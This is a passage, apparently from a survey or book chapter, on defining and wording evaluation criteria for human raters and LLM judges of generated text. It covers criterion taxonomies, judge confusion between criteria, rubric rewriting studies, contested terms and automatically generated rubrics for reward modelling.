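| Accuracy: is factually true | correctness | content | external facts |
| Helpfulness: addresses the request | goodness | content | the input |
| Helpfulness: serves the user's need | goodness | both | the user's situation |

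SummEval's "fluency", which covers faults of grammar and formatting, is closer to the second row than the first. The two kinds of accuracy differ when a summary repeats a newspaper's mistake, because the summary matches its source but is false. Helpfulness is harder to define. Whether an answer helps the parent of a feverish child depends on things the prompt may not mention, such as the child's weight or which medicines are in the house. A judge that has only the prompt and the answer can assess whether the answer addresses the request, but has to guess whether it would help.

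The scheme also shows the flaw in criterion A of the fever rubric. A judge can tell from the answer alone whether it "gives a dose by weight", but needs an external source, such as a dosing table, to tell whether the dose is correct. Whoever writes the rubric still has to decide which table to use and how large an error should count.

### A shared taxonomy and a datasheet

Four years after the list of 71 criteria was published, Belz, Mille and colleagues reported in *QCET* that names and definitions still differed widely. They acknowledged that the list was unwieldy and hard to learn, and turned it into an interactive taxonomy, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy. To extend it, they surveyed another 120 papers from 2022 to 2024, covering language processing in general and automatic metrics as well as human ratings. The 2025 version has 111 criteria. Nearly all the criteria added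 from these papers came from automatic metrics, which suggests that the taxonomy already covered most of what researchers ask people to rate.

QCET is meant to describe what researchers already measure, not to prescribe what they should. Each criterion has a definition, notes, a published example, sample questions for raters and a code that records its classification. The code for grammaticality is QOC-f-1, which stands for quality, output in its own right, correctness, form, and first in its group. The sample questions also specify what raters should disregard. For spelling, raters judge how free a text is of spelling errors, looking only at its form and ignoring its meaning.

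The definitions are less useful than they first appear. Belz and colleagues avoid defining one criterion with words that name another, to keep the criteria separate. As a result, their definition of fluency is circular, since it defines a better system as one that produces more fluent output. A rater would need the accompanying notes, which explain that fluent text flows without making the reader stop abruptly, and that a string of very short, repetitive sentences can be readable without being fluent.

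*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), known as HEDS, addresses poor reporting with a form on which researchers record the details of a human evaluation, including the type, aspect and frame of reference of each criterion. For example, the completed datasheet in *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark of paired sentences in Quebec French, records that the criterion concerns only the form of the output and that raters judged each output in its own right. Readers can use such answers to tell whether two evaluations might be comparable. The answers don't show that the raters understood the criterion in the same way, so readers still need the exact wording of the instructions.

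### 7,418 names from 2020 to 2025

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract details of evaluations from 14,171 papers at four conferences, and based their main analysis on 3,334 papers about text generation. They found 7,418 different criterion strings, counting variants such as "fluency" and "Fluency" separately. A language model then assigned each string to a QCET criterion.

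More than 5,000 strings had no strong match at first and didn't fall into any recognisable cluster. Yang and colleagues added six criteria to the taxonomy: absence of harmful content, absence of bias, engagingness, empathy, creativity and appropriate refusal. QCET had deliberately left social and ethical criteria to other taxonomies, so it lacked criteria that chatbot developers most needed. After a second round of matching, two annotators checked a sample of 155 assignments and gave them average scores of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5.

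However, the model was given only the names, so it mapped every plain "fluency" to QCET's fluency, including any that meant grammaticality. It mapped "accuracy" mostly to a criterion that QCET often uses for whether an output is of the right type, such as whether a question generator has produced a question. It mapped "factual consistency" to factual truth, although a summarisation paper may use the term to mean agreement with the source article. The mapping therefore shows how varied the names are, but not whether researchers who use the same name mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that definitions and context would improve the mapping.

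The names do show a change in what researchers measure. Fluency was the most common criterion in human evaluations (806 papers) but was not among the ten most common for language-model judges. Usefulness, which includes "helpfulness", was in the top ten for language-model judges but not for human evaluations. Papers often used automatic metrics without naming a criterion. In a sample of 50 papers, two annotators agreed that the paper had stated what the metric measured in only 21% of 183 cases. Papers that did say what BLEU, a score based on word overlap, measures gave answers that included coherence, content retention and relevance.

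By 2025, 46% of the papers used language-model judges and 43% used human evaluation. In a hand-checked set of 70 papers, judges' scores for overall quality correlated moderately well with people's, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. Some of that gap may come from differing definitions rather than the judges' ability.

### Whether judges keep criteria apart

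Even a clear definition is of little use if the judge ignores it. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) began to suspect that LLM judges do this after GPT-3.5 scored SummEval's summaries on four aspects. Its scores for different aspects were mostly more like one another than the human experts' scores were, and its score for one aspect sometimes correlated better with the experts' score for another.

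To rule out vague definitions as the cause, they read about 300 papers and wrote definitions of 11 aspects. Like Sai and colleagues, they then damaged texts in one respect at a time, using 18 kinds of edit. GPT-4 made the edits to 1,000 texts, and 40 annotators used a sample to check which aspects each edit should affect. Scores for the other aspects should stay the same.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell on a five-point scale when it had detailed definitions.

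| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

One edit changed a summary so that a man who had recommended other brands over Apple called Apple the best. The grammar was still correct, but edits like this lowered grammaticality scores by an average of 2.78 points. Reordering the sentences barely lowered coherence scores, though it should have. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the relevant damage but worse at leaving unrelated scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge, was worst at both.

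Hu and colleagues also varied the definitions, using five styles:

- *Term*: little more than the name, so that fluency means whether the text is fluent.
- *Simplified*: a short definition, in this case that sentences are grammatical and well written.
- *Default*: the standard definition from their classification.
- *Detailed*: a fuller definition with examples of faults, such as tense errors and duplication.
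- *List*: a definition with a description of each score from 1 to 5.

GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically with all five, which led Hu and colleagues to suggest that it relied mainly on the name. They also raise the possibility that their definitions matched what the model already understood by the names, in which case following either would give the same scores. Two of their results suggest that the definitions had some influence. Scores for different aspects were more alike when the definitions were shorter, and a detailed definition helped with an unfamiliar term, "non-hallucination". When they took definitions from published papers, including one that mixed fluency with grammaticality, the wording affected people's scores and, more weakly, the models'.

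The confusion persisted even when the prompt contained no criterion, so bad grammar and contradictions seem to have lowered these models' scores by default. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Asking it to list errors first, as in MQM, or to check its own evaluation didn't reliably solve the problem either.

### Evidence from newer judges

These models are now several generations old. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When the models judged whether answers to questions were accurate, detailed prompts reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed how often they were right, presumably because wrong fails replaced some of the wrong passes. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via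 Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make scores more consistent across versions of a prompt, although no model was acceptably consistent on every criterion.

Different judges may also interpret the same criterion name differently. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), LLM judges agreed fairly well on whether a response to a prompt about violence was a refusal, which is visible in the text, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. The paper concludes that the models "do not share a common definition of safety".

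Sometimes the judge follows its instructions, but the researcher's label for what it measures is wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a system of AI agents that work together. A judge was supposed to count hallucinations, meaning false claims that an agent makes itself, but its question covered any statement that contradicted the facts. The judge therefore marked agents as hallucinating when they merely reported a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when scored the same way, so a better model would not have fixed it. The error also affected some conditions more than others, which biased the comparison between them.

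Agreement with human labels may not reveal such problems. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges designed to be blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Criteria also overlap in human ratings, as SummEval's crowd workers showed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore compares this "halo effect" in LLM judges' essay scores with that of trained human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tries to limit the effect in its main runs by having judges assess one criterion at a time, but Hu and colleagues' test without any criterion suggests that this may not be enough.

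None of these 2026 studies repeats Hu and colleagues' edits on current models, and testing whether a judge follows a criterion's name or its definition would need a different experiment. A researcher could keep the word "fluency" but define it as something else, such as the absence of repetition, and see which one the scores follow. The answer matters most for general principles such as the museum rubric's "clear and well-organised communication", where a judge may already have its own standard. A criterion such as "names warning signs that need a doctor" has no familiar one-word name that a judge could use in place of the definition, although the judge could still lower a response's score for bad spelling.

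## Wording a criterion so that it can be judged

Suppose the fever rubric had started with the single criterion "The answer is safe." Judges could apply it differently. One might fail any answer that gives a dose, because a parent could misread it, while another might pass any answer that wouldn't obviously poison the child. Rewording the criterion can rule out most of these readings, but each change also leaves something out.

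### Rewriting "the answer is safe"

"Safe" covers several things at once, so the author first *splits it into single requirements*. This gives three items close to criteria A, B and C, except that the first now requires a correct dose of paracetamol. The judge no longer has to weigh a good dose against a missing warning. But the split drops every danger the author didn't think of. An answer that suggests an ice bath might have failed "safe" but can pass all three items. The author could add an item for "any other advice that could harm the child", but that brings back the original problem on a smaller scale.

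The aspirin item describes the fault and has a negative weight. The rubric's writer could instead reward an answer that "does not recommend aspirin", but judges sometimes get negated criteria backwards. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives an example from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations that physicians helped to grade. An answer meets the criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. Two judges marked an answer made up entirely of questions as meeting it, even though one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had just explained correctly that the answer failed.

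Next, the author *states everything the judge needs*. For the dose, the author copies the figures from a dosing table into the criterion, say 10 to 15 mg per kilogram, at most four times in 24 hours. The judge then only has to compare the answer with the criterion, and an answer that recommends a tenfold overdose fails. But any mistake in the table affects every verdict, and a good answer about ibuprofen, which has a different dose, also fails unless the author adds a second set of figures.

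The item on warning signs still needs a *threshold*, because "names warning signs" doesn't specify how many are enough. The author might require at least three from a list of five. Judges can count signs more consistently than they can decide whether an answer names enough of them. However, an answer that names only the two most urgent signs would then fail, while one that names three less urgent signs would pass.

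Finally, the author adds *a passing and a failing example*:

> The answer names at least three of these signs that a feverish child needs a doctor: trouble breathing, a stiff neck, a rash that does not fade when pressed, unusual drowsiness, or an age under three months.
> Pass: "Call a doctor if she is struggling to breathe, has a stiff neck or is hard to wake."
> Fail: "See a doctor if she gets worse or you are worried."

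The examples show how specific a sign has to be, and that "hard to wake" counts as drowsiness. But a judge may treat them as the only acceptable answers. To guard against this in *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for AI research agents, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told judges that the examples in a criterion were correct but not exhaustive. The two examples above are also easy cases, so they don't help a judge with an answer that mentions "a rash" but leaves out the pressing test.

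### Context and examples

Huynh and colleagues measured how much such changes help. They had two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, score three sets of school essays that humans had also scored, covering 13 aspects in total, and varied only the rubric. A judge scored all the aspects of an essay in one call in the *batch* version and each aspect in its own call in the *separate* version. The *edited* version used separate calls and added three sample essays with high, medium and low scores, along with background such as a reminder that students writing under a time limit had no chance to revise.

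The table gives each judge's agreement with the human scores (Kendall's tau) for the first set of essays.

| Aspect | GPT-4o, separate | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, separate | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
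| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

The edits significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 aspects. Llama's agreement rose significantly on two aspects and fell significantly on three (organisation, word choice and sentence fluency). GPT-4o's agreement started lower on the first set, so it may have had more to learn from the samples. Either way, an author who tests a new wording on one judge can't assume that it will help another.

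The edited version added both background and examples, so these results don't show the effect of each. In another comparison, Huynh and colleagues changed only the examples, cutting the sample essays that came with the whole-essay rubrics from between 10 and 18 to three. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the first set and from 0.695 to 0.687 on the second, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. The samples for the first two sets explained their scores and those for the third did not, so the explanations may have mattered more than the scores. The failing example in the fever criterion could also include an explanation, such as "names no specific sign".

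Examples also seem to help only when they concern the criterion being judged. For InfoBench's yes-or-no questions, the examples came from other instructions with different questions. Adding them barely changed GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (0.464 to 0.471) and slightly lowered Llama's (0.445 to 0.426).

Separate calls made a much larger difference on InfoBench. When GPT-4o answered all the questions about an output at once, its agreement was only 0.167, and Llama's was 0.166. Both were heavily biased towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which an early impression influences later verdicts. On the essays, separate calls were significantly better for Llama on 11 of the 13 aspects, but for GPT-4o they were better on six and worse on four.

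The evidence that complexity lowers agreement is weaker. The first set of essays had the most complex whole-essay rubric, with several interrelated qualities at each score level, and GPT-4o agreed with people least on that set. Its agreement there was higher for most single aspects than for the whole essay, while on the other two sets it was lower for most single aspects. Huynh and colleagues infer that the complex rubric caused the low agreement. But they did not compare a simple and a complex rubric on the same essays, and the sets also differ in writing task and scale. Llama's results don't fit the explanation either, since its agreement on the first set was higher for the whole essay (0.576) than for any single aspect.

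### When a model lengthens the criteria

Sharma and colleagues tested wording on criteria more like those in the fever rubric. Their benchmark has 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, and people wrote each criterion for one particular request. Nine annotators graded 303 reports from three commercial research agents, and language models graded the same reports.

They measured agreement with *macro F1*. For a single verdict, such as "met", precision is how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict, and recall is the share of the annotators' "met" verdicts that it reproduces. F1 combines the two:

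F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average over the possible verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

Sharma and colleagues then had a model write two altered versions of every criterion. The first only deleted the short lists of examples, and the second added facts, definitions and further examples. The table gives macro F1 for yes-or-no verdicts.

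| Reports from | Examples deleted | Original criteria | Lengthened criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The examples added one to three points, while lengthening the criteria lowered the result by about twenty. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the longer versions changed the original meaning and emphasis, and conclude that clarity comes from precision, not elaboration.

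The prompt used to lengthen the criteria makes the cause hard to identify. It specified a single sentence of about 100 words, so the new criteria were probably hard to read. It also included an instruction to add "any information that may be missing", which encourages new requirements. For example, a model lengthening "names warning signs that need a doctor" might add that the answer should explain how to take a temperature. The judge would then fail answers that the annotators had passed, even if it read the new criterion correctly. The annotators presumably used the original wording, which would put any altered version at a disadvantage.

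In the same study, macro F1 fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.53 and 0.57 when judges could also choose "partially satisfied". Part of that drop is expected, because three verdicts are harder to match than two. But a middle verdict also requires two thresholds instead of one, and the judges had only a general instruction that some elements should be present but incomplete.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

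A rubric author can't always tell in advance which words judges will read differently. One way to find out, without human labels, is to run several judges and see where they disagree. Han and Kim tested this with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used 400 summaries from SummEval, 1,000 items from HealthBench and 360 chatbot replies from the USR dialogue dataset.

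The procedure has three steps:

1. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric for each aspect into clauses. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria, so the editor left those as they were.
2. On a fifth of the data, every judge gives a verdict on each clause and a short reason. Five judges form ten pairs, and the share of pairs with different verdicts shows how disputed the clause is. If three judges pass an answer and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree.
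3. The editor rewrites the most disputed clauses, up to half of those for an aspect and never more than five. It sees the items that divided the judges and the reasons they gave. If all five judges passed some items and failed others, the rewritten clause also includes examples of each.

The judges then scored the rest of the data with the original and the rewritten rubrics. As a control, the editor rewrote an equal number of the remaining clauses, chosen at random. Without this control, a gain might only show that any rewriting helps.

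| Dataset | Judges' alpha, compared with the original | Judges' alpha, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 (Kendall's tau) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 (macro F1) |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 (rank correlation) |

Han and Kim decided beforehand to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Only the two SummEval gains met both conditions. The judges there agreed with one another more, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change (the interval runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small effect in either direction is possible). On HealthBench, the fall in agreement with physicians was not significant after correction for the nine planned comparisons.

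HealthBench was a weak test of the procedure. The editor rewrote only five of its 34 criteria. Those five applied to 15% of the evaluation items, and none of them received examples. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several aspects. Han and Kim can't tell whether this explains the null results.

Han and Kim also give a possible explanation for the SummEval result. When judges read a clause in two ways, their verdicts reveal the split but not which reading the human annotators had in mind. Suppose the fever judges disagree about whether an answer "recommends aspirin" if it mentions aspirin only as a last resort. An editor could add that last resorts don't count, but all five judges would then agree on a verdict that is wrong by the doctors' standard. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original annotation instructions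 to decide how to rewrite them.

Huynh and colleagues' figures contain a similar pattern. For word choice in the first set of essays, the edits raised agreement between GPT-4o and Llama from 0.616 to 0.639 while Llama's agreement with people fell.

Han and Kim also found that presenting the rubric as a list of clauses, without rewriting it, slightly lowered the judges' alpha on SummEval (0.577 to 0.556) and HealthBench (0.375 to 0.358). Each judge still read the whole list for an aspect and gave one score, so this result is compatible with Huynh and colleagues' finding that separate calls help. Splitting a criterion may achieve little if the judge has to combine the clauses into a single score.

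In another condition, the editor rewrote each rubric once, without seeing any disagreements, and was told not to add new ideas. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. This suggests that the damage in ResearchRubrics came from the added material and not from having a model write it, though the two studies used different judges and data.

The study is a preprint. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses in their own version-controlled file rather than with an outside registry. They list their changes to the plan before the evaluation, such as replacing one judge. Three of the five judges come from the same model family as the editor, which may have favoured wordings that those judges interpret the same way.

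### Vague terms and contested terms

An author who asks people which reading of a criterion is right may find that they disagree too. Huynh and colleagues found that, on InfoBench's overall scores, GPT-4o's correlation with the experts' average (tau) was 0.792 where all three experts agreed, 0.559 where two did and 0.220 where none did. Better wording can resolve only some of these disagreements.

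A term is *vague* when nobody has said where its boundary lies. "Names warning signs" is vague about how many signs are required, and most people would accept either two or three as long as every judge used the same number. A term is *contested* when people understand one another but still want it to mean different things. Any definition of a contested term favours some of those people over others.

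*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) takes an example from a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The judge has to apply terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which political traditions understand differently. The rubric's author could define a legitimate viewpoint as one that a sizeable share of the public holds, or as one that doesn't conflict with established facts. The first definition could admit a popular but false belief about vaccines and exclude a proposal to abolish all national borders, which few people support. The second would do the reverse. Judges might apply either definition with near-perfect agreement, but their agreement would not show that the rubric's author had chosen the right one.

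The boundary between the two kinds of term is not always sharp. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate *ambiguity*, where a word has several distinct meanings, from *vagueness*, where a word has one meaning with unclear limits. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a definition can specify which. Even then, someone has to decide how much emotional harm counts as harmful, and that decision may also involve values. Wording can reduce this vagueness, but it can't cover every borderline case.

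*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats disagreement mainly as a fault to reduce. He, Nadeem and colleagues turned 56 principles from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models into rules and asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models did not all agree in more than half of the conversations. They split in over 85% of conversations on two of those rules, one about equality and one requiring the response to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

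They measure the disagreement over a case s under a set of rules C by its entropy:

D(C, s) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. Entropy is 0 when all five judges agree and about 0.97 bits when they split three to two. The best rules are those that minimise

(the highest D(C, s) over all cases) + λΩ(C)

where Ω penalises rules that are undesirable in other ways, for instance because they are too long or stray too far from the original, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. He and colleagues also tried leaving the rules alone and telling every judge to interpret them in the same way, such as narrowly or broadly. On the five most disputed rules, judges without such guidance usually disagreed most or nearly so, but for the rule about humanity's benefit only a few of the 12 interpretive strategies helped.

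Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this treats disagreement as noise. They argue that when judges disagree about what benefits humanity, the rule leaves open a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. If every judge agreed, the choice would still exist but go unnoticed, which could be worse. The formula does not address this objection because it has no term for what the people who wrote the rules meant or what the people affected by them want. Han and Kim's procedure also omits both.

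There are good reasons to leave some terms open. He et al. acknowledge two from legislation: people who disagree can still adopt a law if its wording allows several readings, and open language can adapt to circumstances its drafters didn't foresee. Gur-Arieh et al. add that hard cases prompt people to reconsider their categories, whereas forcing a yes or no hides that a case was hard.

These benefits depend on someone deliberating over the hard cases. A court that interprets an open term gives reasons, and a higher court can overrule it. A rubric judge has to return a verdict on every answer, so if "legitimate viewpoint" is left undefined, the judge has to decide what it means. It may fall back on its own idea of the term, as Hu and colleagues suspected GPT-3.5 did, and make that decision thousands of times without review.

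Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one way, taken from content moderation, to keep people involved. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case back to the people who write the policy. They also suggest replacing an abstract definition with a set of decided cases and asking the model which of them a new case most resembles. Both methods take more work than a single verdict, and the second still requires someone to decide the initial cases.

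The same problem could arise with the fever rubric if its author added "respects the parent's wishes" and a parent wrote that they would rather avoid medicine. One doctor might want the answer to explain how to keep the child comfortable without medicine, and another might want it to recommend paracetamol anyway. The author could word either requirement precisely enough for every judge to agree on whether an answer met it, but would first have to choose which doctor to follow.

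## Who writes the criteria, and when they change

Whoever wrote the fever rubric knew that feverish children should not take aspirin. Few developers can pay someone with that kind of knowledge to write a rubric for every prompt in a large training set, so they often use a language model instead. The criteria it writes depend on whether it is given the prompt alone, the prompt with a good answer, or the prompt with both a good answer and a worse one.

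### Experts, and a model that sees only the prompt

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses human-written rubrics for two sets of training prompts. The first set has 1,500 everyday prompts with about ten criteria each. The second has 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with about 18 expert-written criteria each. One expert rubric is for grading a plan to make a hydrocarbon from glyoxal. Six of its 20 criteria deduct points, five of them for specific chemical errors such as a geometrically impossible structure. A rubric writer needs to know the subject well to predict such errors.

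Rezaei and colleagues also had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write rubrics from the same prompts without seeing any answers. They trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on the human and synthetic rubrics. The human rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures. On the everyday prompts, a separate judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's in 62.2% of cases with human rubrics and 52.8% with synthetic ones. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the model trained on synthetic rubrics did slightly better, with 36.6% correct against 36.2%.

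*RubricRAG* (2026) compares human-written rubrics at several levels of detail and finds that those written for the individual prompt are best at ranking a good answer above a bad one. The bad answers came from a model given randomly chosen rubrics, so many of these answers may have been easy to spot.

Experts writing rubrics tend to focus more on what an answer should contain than on what it should avoid. Rezaei and colleagues describe a question about testing for carbon dioxide where one criterion gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that also includes an irrelevant remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate still gets all 9.

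A model given only the prompt tends instead to write criteria that would suit almost any prompt, or that have little to do with the answers models actually give. For the fever question, it might write "gives accurate medical advice", which leaves the judge to work out the right dose.

### Starting from a reference answer

One remedy is to show the model a reference answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, did this for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. Their method has three stages:

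1. A model reads the prompt, a reference answer and a list of principles for good criteria, such as testing one thing at a time. It then writes a candidate rubric.
2. Several different models do the same, and a further call merges their rubrics, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
3. A model compares two answers that scored highly and adds criteria for whatever makes an excellent answer exceptional. A check that code is correct might gain a stricter companion about unusual inputs and running time.

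To measure what each stage contributes, Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the rubrics from each version of the method and tested it on two medical benchmarks.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, without the three stages | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a reference answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several models as well | 65.0 | 75.6 |
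| With the harder criteria as well | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The second row adds both the principles and the reference answer, so the gain could come from either. Li and colleagues also created new rubrics for the questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 study that includes its own comparison of human and synthetic rubrics. Training on the new rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1, although some of that gain may come from using newer models to write them.

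A rubric based on a single reference answer can treat that answer's choices as requirements. For example, if the reference answer suggests paracetamol, the rubric could reject answers that suggest ibuprofen. Merging rubrics from several models helps only if at least one of those rubrics allows the alternative.

The third stage picks its two model answers by their scores on the earlier rubric. If that rubric let a tenfold overdose through, as criterion A did, an answer containing the overdose could become a standard for others to match. Li and colleagues report that even a strong model, Qwen3-235B, scores only about 0.6 out of 1 on the finished rubrics, which they take as evidence that the criteria leave room for improvement. But irrelevant criteria would also keep scores low. The medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria, although the first-stage principles set a maximum of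 25.

Li and colleagues also left out criteria with negative weights. Including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to judges' poor accuracy on such criteria. A fever rubric made this way would have to award points for avoiding aspirin instead of deducting points for recommending it.

### What separates a preferred answer from a rejected one

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show the model two answers to the prompt and tell it which one is preferred. The model then writes criteria that explain the choice and labels each one as a hard rule or a principle, as in the museum rubric. A model shown the two fever answers and told that the dry one is better would almost certainly write a criterion about the aspirin.

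Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics. They give the model the two answers again, with the new rubric but without the label, and it predicts which answer is better. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the rubric. They use the remaining rubrics to train two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write rubrics and one to judge pairs of answers with them.

Together, the two trained models averaged 68.5 across benchmarks that mostly test whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. The same base model scored 58.9 when it was only prompted to write a rubric and then judge. Because Liu and colleagues trained both the writer and the judge, this difference doesn't show how much the rubrics improved.

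In another of their comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 64.9 without a rubric and 71.3 with one written by GPT-4.1-mini. The rubric helped most on a test of precise instruction following, where it raised the score from 13.2 to 42.5, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 89.6 to 79.6. A rubric may work less well than a general impression when the prompt has few explicit requirements.

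Comparing two answers can only reveal differences between them. If both fever answers omit the maximum daily dose, the comparison won't suggest a criterion about it. The filter also accepts or rejects a rubric as a whole, so a rubric with one decisive criterion can pass even if it includes several useless ones. In one published example, the task is to describe a character vividly in fewer than two paragraphs. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria checks the length, and the other six overlap heavily on imagery, originality and focus.

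Which criteria pass the filter also depends on the labels. For the medical and science prompts, reward models were used to label answers as preferred or rejected. If those models scored longer answers higher, "gives a thorough explanation" could pass simply because it predicts their labels.

### Training a model to write useful criteria

In OpenRubrics, the rubric writer learns by imitating examples. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the rubric writer with reinforcement learning. Its system, Rubric-ARM, has a generator that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and a judge that uses the rubric to choose between two answers. The generator's reward is 1 if the judge picks the answer the dataset records as preferred, and 0 otherwise.

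Both models start with some training on synthetic examples and then take turns learning. First the judge learns from rubrics the generator has already written, while the generator stays fixed. The judge earns one reward for choosing correctly and another for addressing every criterion in the required format. Then the judge stays fixed while the generator learns.

Xu and colleagues give a mathematical reason for training the judge first. The noise (variance) in the generator's training signal has two parts:

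E[p(1 − p)‖u‖²] + Var(p·u)

Here p is the probability that the judge chooses correctly with a given rubric, and u is the direction of the update that would make the generator more likely to write that rubric. The first part comes from chance in the judge's verdict. The second comes from differences between rubrics, and it disappears when the judge trains on a fixed rubric. Under an assumption about the relative size of the two models' updates, the generator's signal is therefore noisier than the judge's early in training, so it helps to have a reliable judge before the generator starts to learn.

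The experiments support this. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on the same benchmarks, and reversing the order of training lowered the average to 72.4. The OpenRubrics system averaged 70.1 in Xu and colleagues' results, slightly higher than the 68.5 in its original paper.

Like the OpenRubrics filter, this reward depends only on predicting recorded preferences. A false or irrelevant criterion earns the generator the same reward as a sound one if it leads the judge to the recorded choice. Since the generator adapts to one judge, its criteria may also rely on how that judge reads certain words. Neither problem would show up in the accuracy figures.

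### Nine practitioners and criteria drift

All these methods produce a rubric before anyone reads the answers it will score. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people try to settle their criteria while reading answers. Few of them had managed to settle their criteria beforehand.

The study used EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. It suggests criteria, which the user can edit, then writes several possible checks for each one, either as code or as a prompt for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picks the checks that best match those marks.

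Nine practitioners with experience building products on language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The default task was to extract up to three well-known people, organisations or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Seven participants began with criteria and two began by grading outputs. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted.

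While grading, five participants saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected and wanted to add criteria. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Another had ruled out hashtags, then saw outputs that had turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and was no longer sure what the rule should be. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading.

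Drift also affected the grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

The study is small, and nobody measured whether the revised criteria were better than the original ones. Participants might have settled on stable criteria with more time, though Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the changes depended on the model's outputs and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing what a rule means, and to teachers who revise a marking scheme after seeing their students' common mistakes.

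If a rubric written in advance later needs new criteria, its first draft was incomplete. The author can partly prevent this by grading a sample of answers before training begins, but the sample will still miss faults that appear only after the policy has changed.

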